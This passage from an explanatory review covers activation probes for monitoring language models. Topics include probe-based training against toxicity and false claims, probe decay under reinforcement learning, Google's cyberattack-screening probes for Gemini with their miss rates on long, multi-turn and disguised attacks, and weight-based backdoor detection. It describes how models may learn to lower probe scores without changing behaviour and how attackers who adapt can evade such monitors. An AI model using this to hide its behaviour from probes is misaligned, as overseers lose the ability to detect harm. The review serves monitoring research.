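SOLiD uses the probe only to label answers. A more direct approach is to train the model to lower its probe score, but this can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used Gemma-3-1B to test how much training a model against a probe damages probes' ability to detect toxicity. In one method, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and the model learned to prefer the least toxic one. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the training objective as a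 penalty. They then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes held out from training, and of new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, chosen by a text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
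| Preferences, chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. Fine-tuning against one probe lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.942, but a new probe reached 0.973, so the model still contained the information. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining the probe restores high accuracy and makes large sets of probes mostly unnecessary. However, when the model was trained with a text classifier, even a new probe reached only 0.770. They suggest that choosing replies by probe score creates an incentive to preserve the features that the probe reads.

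They ran each condition only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 15% is a single reply. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, unlike the behaviours that developers most need probes for.

A probe can keep a high AUROC after further training of the model even if its old threshold no longer works. Suppose a probe scores two toxic replies 3 and 2 and two harmless ones −1 and −2, and flags anything above zero. If training lowers every score by 4, the toxic replies score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones −5 and −6. The AUROC is still 1 because the ranking hasn't changed, but the probe no longer flags anything. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in their experiment, and that moving the threshold would recover much of the accuracy.

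Updating the probe during training may also produce better behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against a fixed probe left much of the harmful behaviour in place, while training against a continually updated probe greatly reduced it. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards about as well as before. The improved behaviour was sometimes odd. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals gave a harmless recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas instead of the refusal a developer would probably expect.

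Another safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. The model under training wrote corrections to its own claims, the frozen copy read them, and probes on the frozen copy's activations supplied the reward. The trained model could change its reward only by changing what it wrote, because it could not directly alter the activations that the probes read.

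False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. The other 48 required a second set of probes to run alongside the model and flag doubtful claims for correction. In one test, these probes caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of their flags were correct. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked each correction by web search. Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so the study would not reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

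Probes can also deteriorate when nobody trains against them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fixed at the start, but only to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint. But *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still detect the truth in models that had come to give the same verdict every time. Refitting is a sensible precaution, but it requires labelled examples of the behaviour, and Cundy and Gleave point out that a model that rarely lies may produce too few.

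Sometimes a probe that seems to have failed was never measuring truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on models that follow their instructions. In that data the true answer is always the prescribed answer, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. When the instructions call for a lie, the two answers differ, and a probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.37 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.63 for the prescribed answer.

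### Screening requests to Gemini

Google uses probes in its commercial products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Harmful requests look much like legitimate questions about security and programming, so false alarms are a constant problem. Having a second language model read every prompt could double the cost if that model were as capable as Gemini. A probe costs less because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway.

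The probes were trained on 3,175 prompts, using activations from halfway through the model, and tested on prompts that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple linear probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts.

| Test prompts | Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | false alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
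| Harmless security questions | false alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary requests | false alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model | miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

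The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a ten-token harmful request scores 5 per token and all other text scores −1. In a 20-token prompt the average is (50 − 10)/20 = 2, and the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt the average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses it. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which is 5 for both prompts.

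Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because harmless text has more chances to score highly by accident. One variant that used the highest score of any single token gave false alarms on 82% of long ordinary requests. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that the selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. They also tested a combination in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either method alone. This error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 wrong flags per million ordinary requests. The uncertainty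 ranges were wide, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Judging an answer and judging a model

The distinction made by the commenter on Marks's post also separates activation probes from methods that examine weights. An activation probe classifies what the model is processing now. It needs almost no extra compute, even on the largest models, but it does need the relevant input. If a model has a backdoor and no user has typed the trigger, a lie detector can monitor millions of conversations without revealing anything about the backdoor. A method that examines weights might flag the hidden behaviour before it appears.

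There is much less evidence for weight methods. It comes from the tiny transformers of Weight Oracles, from fine-tuned models whose base model is public, and from large labelled families of networks. Fully understanding even a tiny network is hard. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the center considers challenging test cases. But detecting a backdoor doesn't require full understanding, and comparing weights has recovered triggers from models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

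An activation probe flags a particular answer or request, which an expert can read, while a weight method may give only a score. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals has to rest at least partly on the model's behaviour to persuade people. By that standard, a score alone would persuade few people, so a weight method would also have to recover the trigger.

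The two approaches can also work together. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, for example, uses changes in the weights to decide which directions to watch in the activations. Like any activation probe, though, it can detect something only when the model processes a relevant input.
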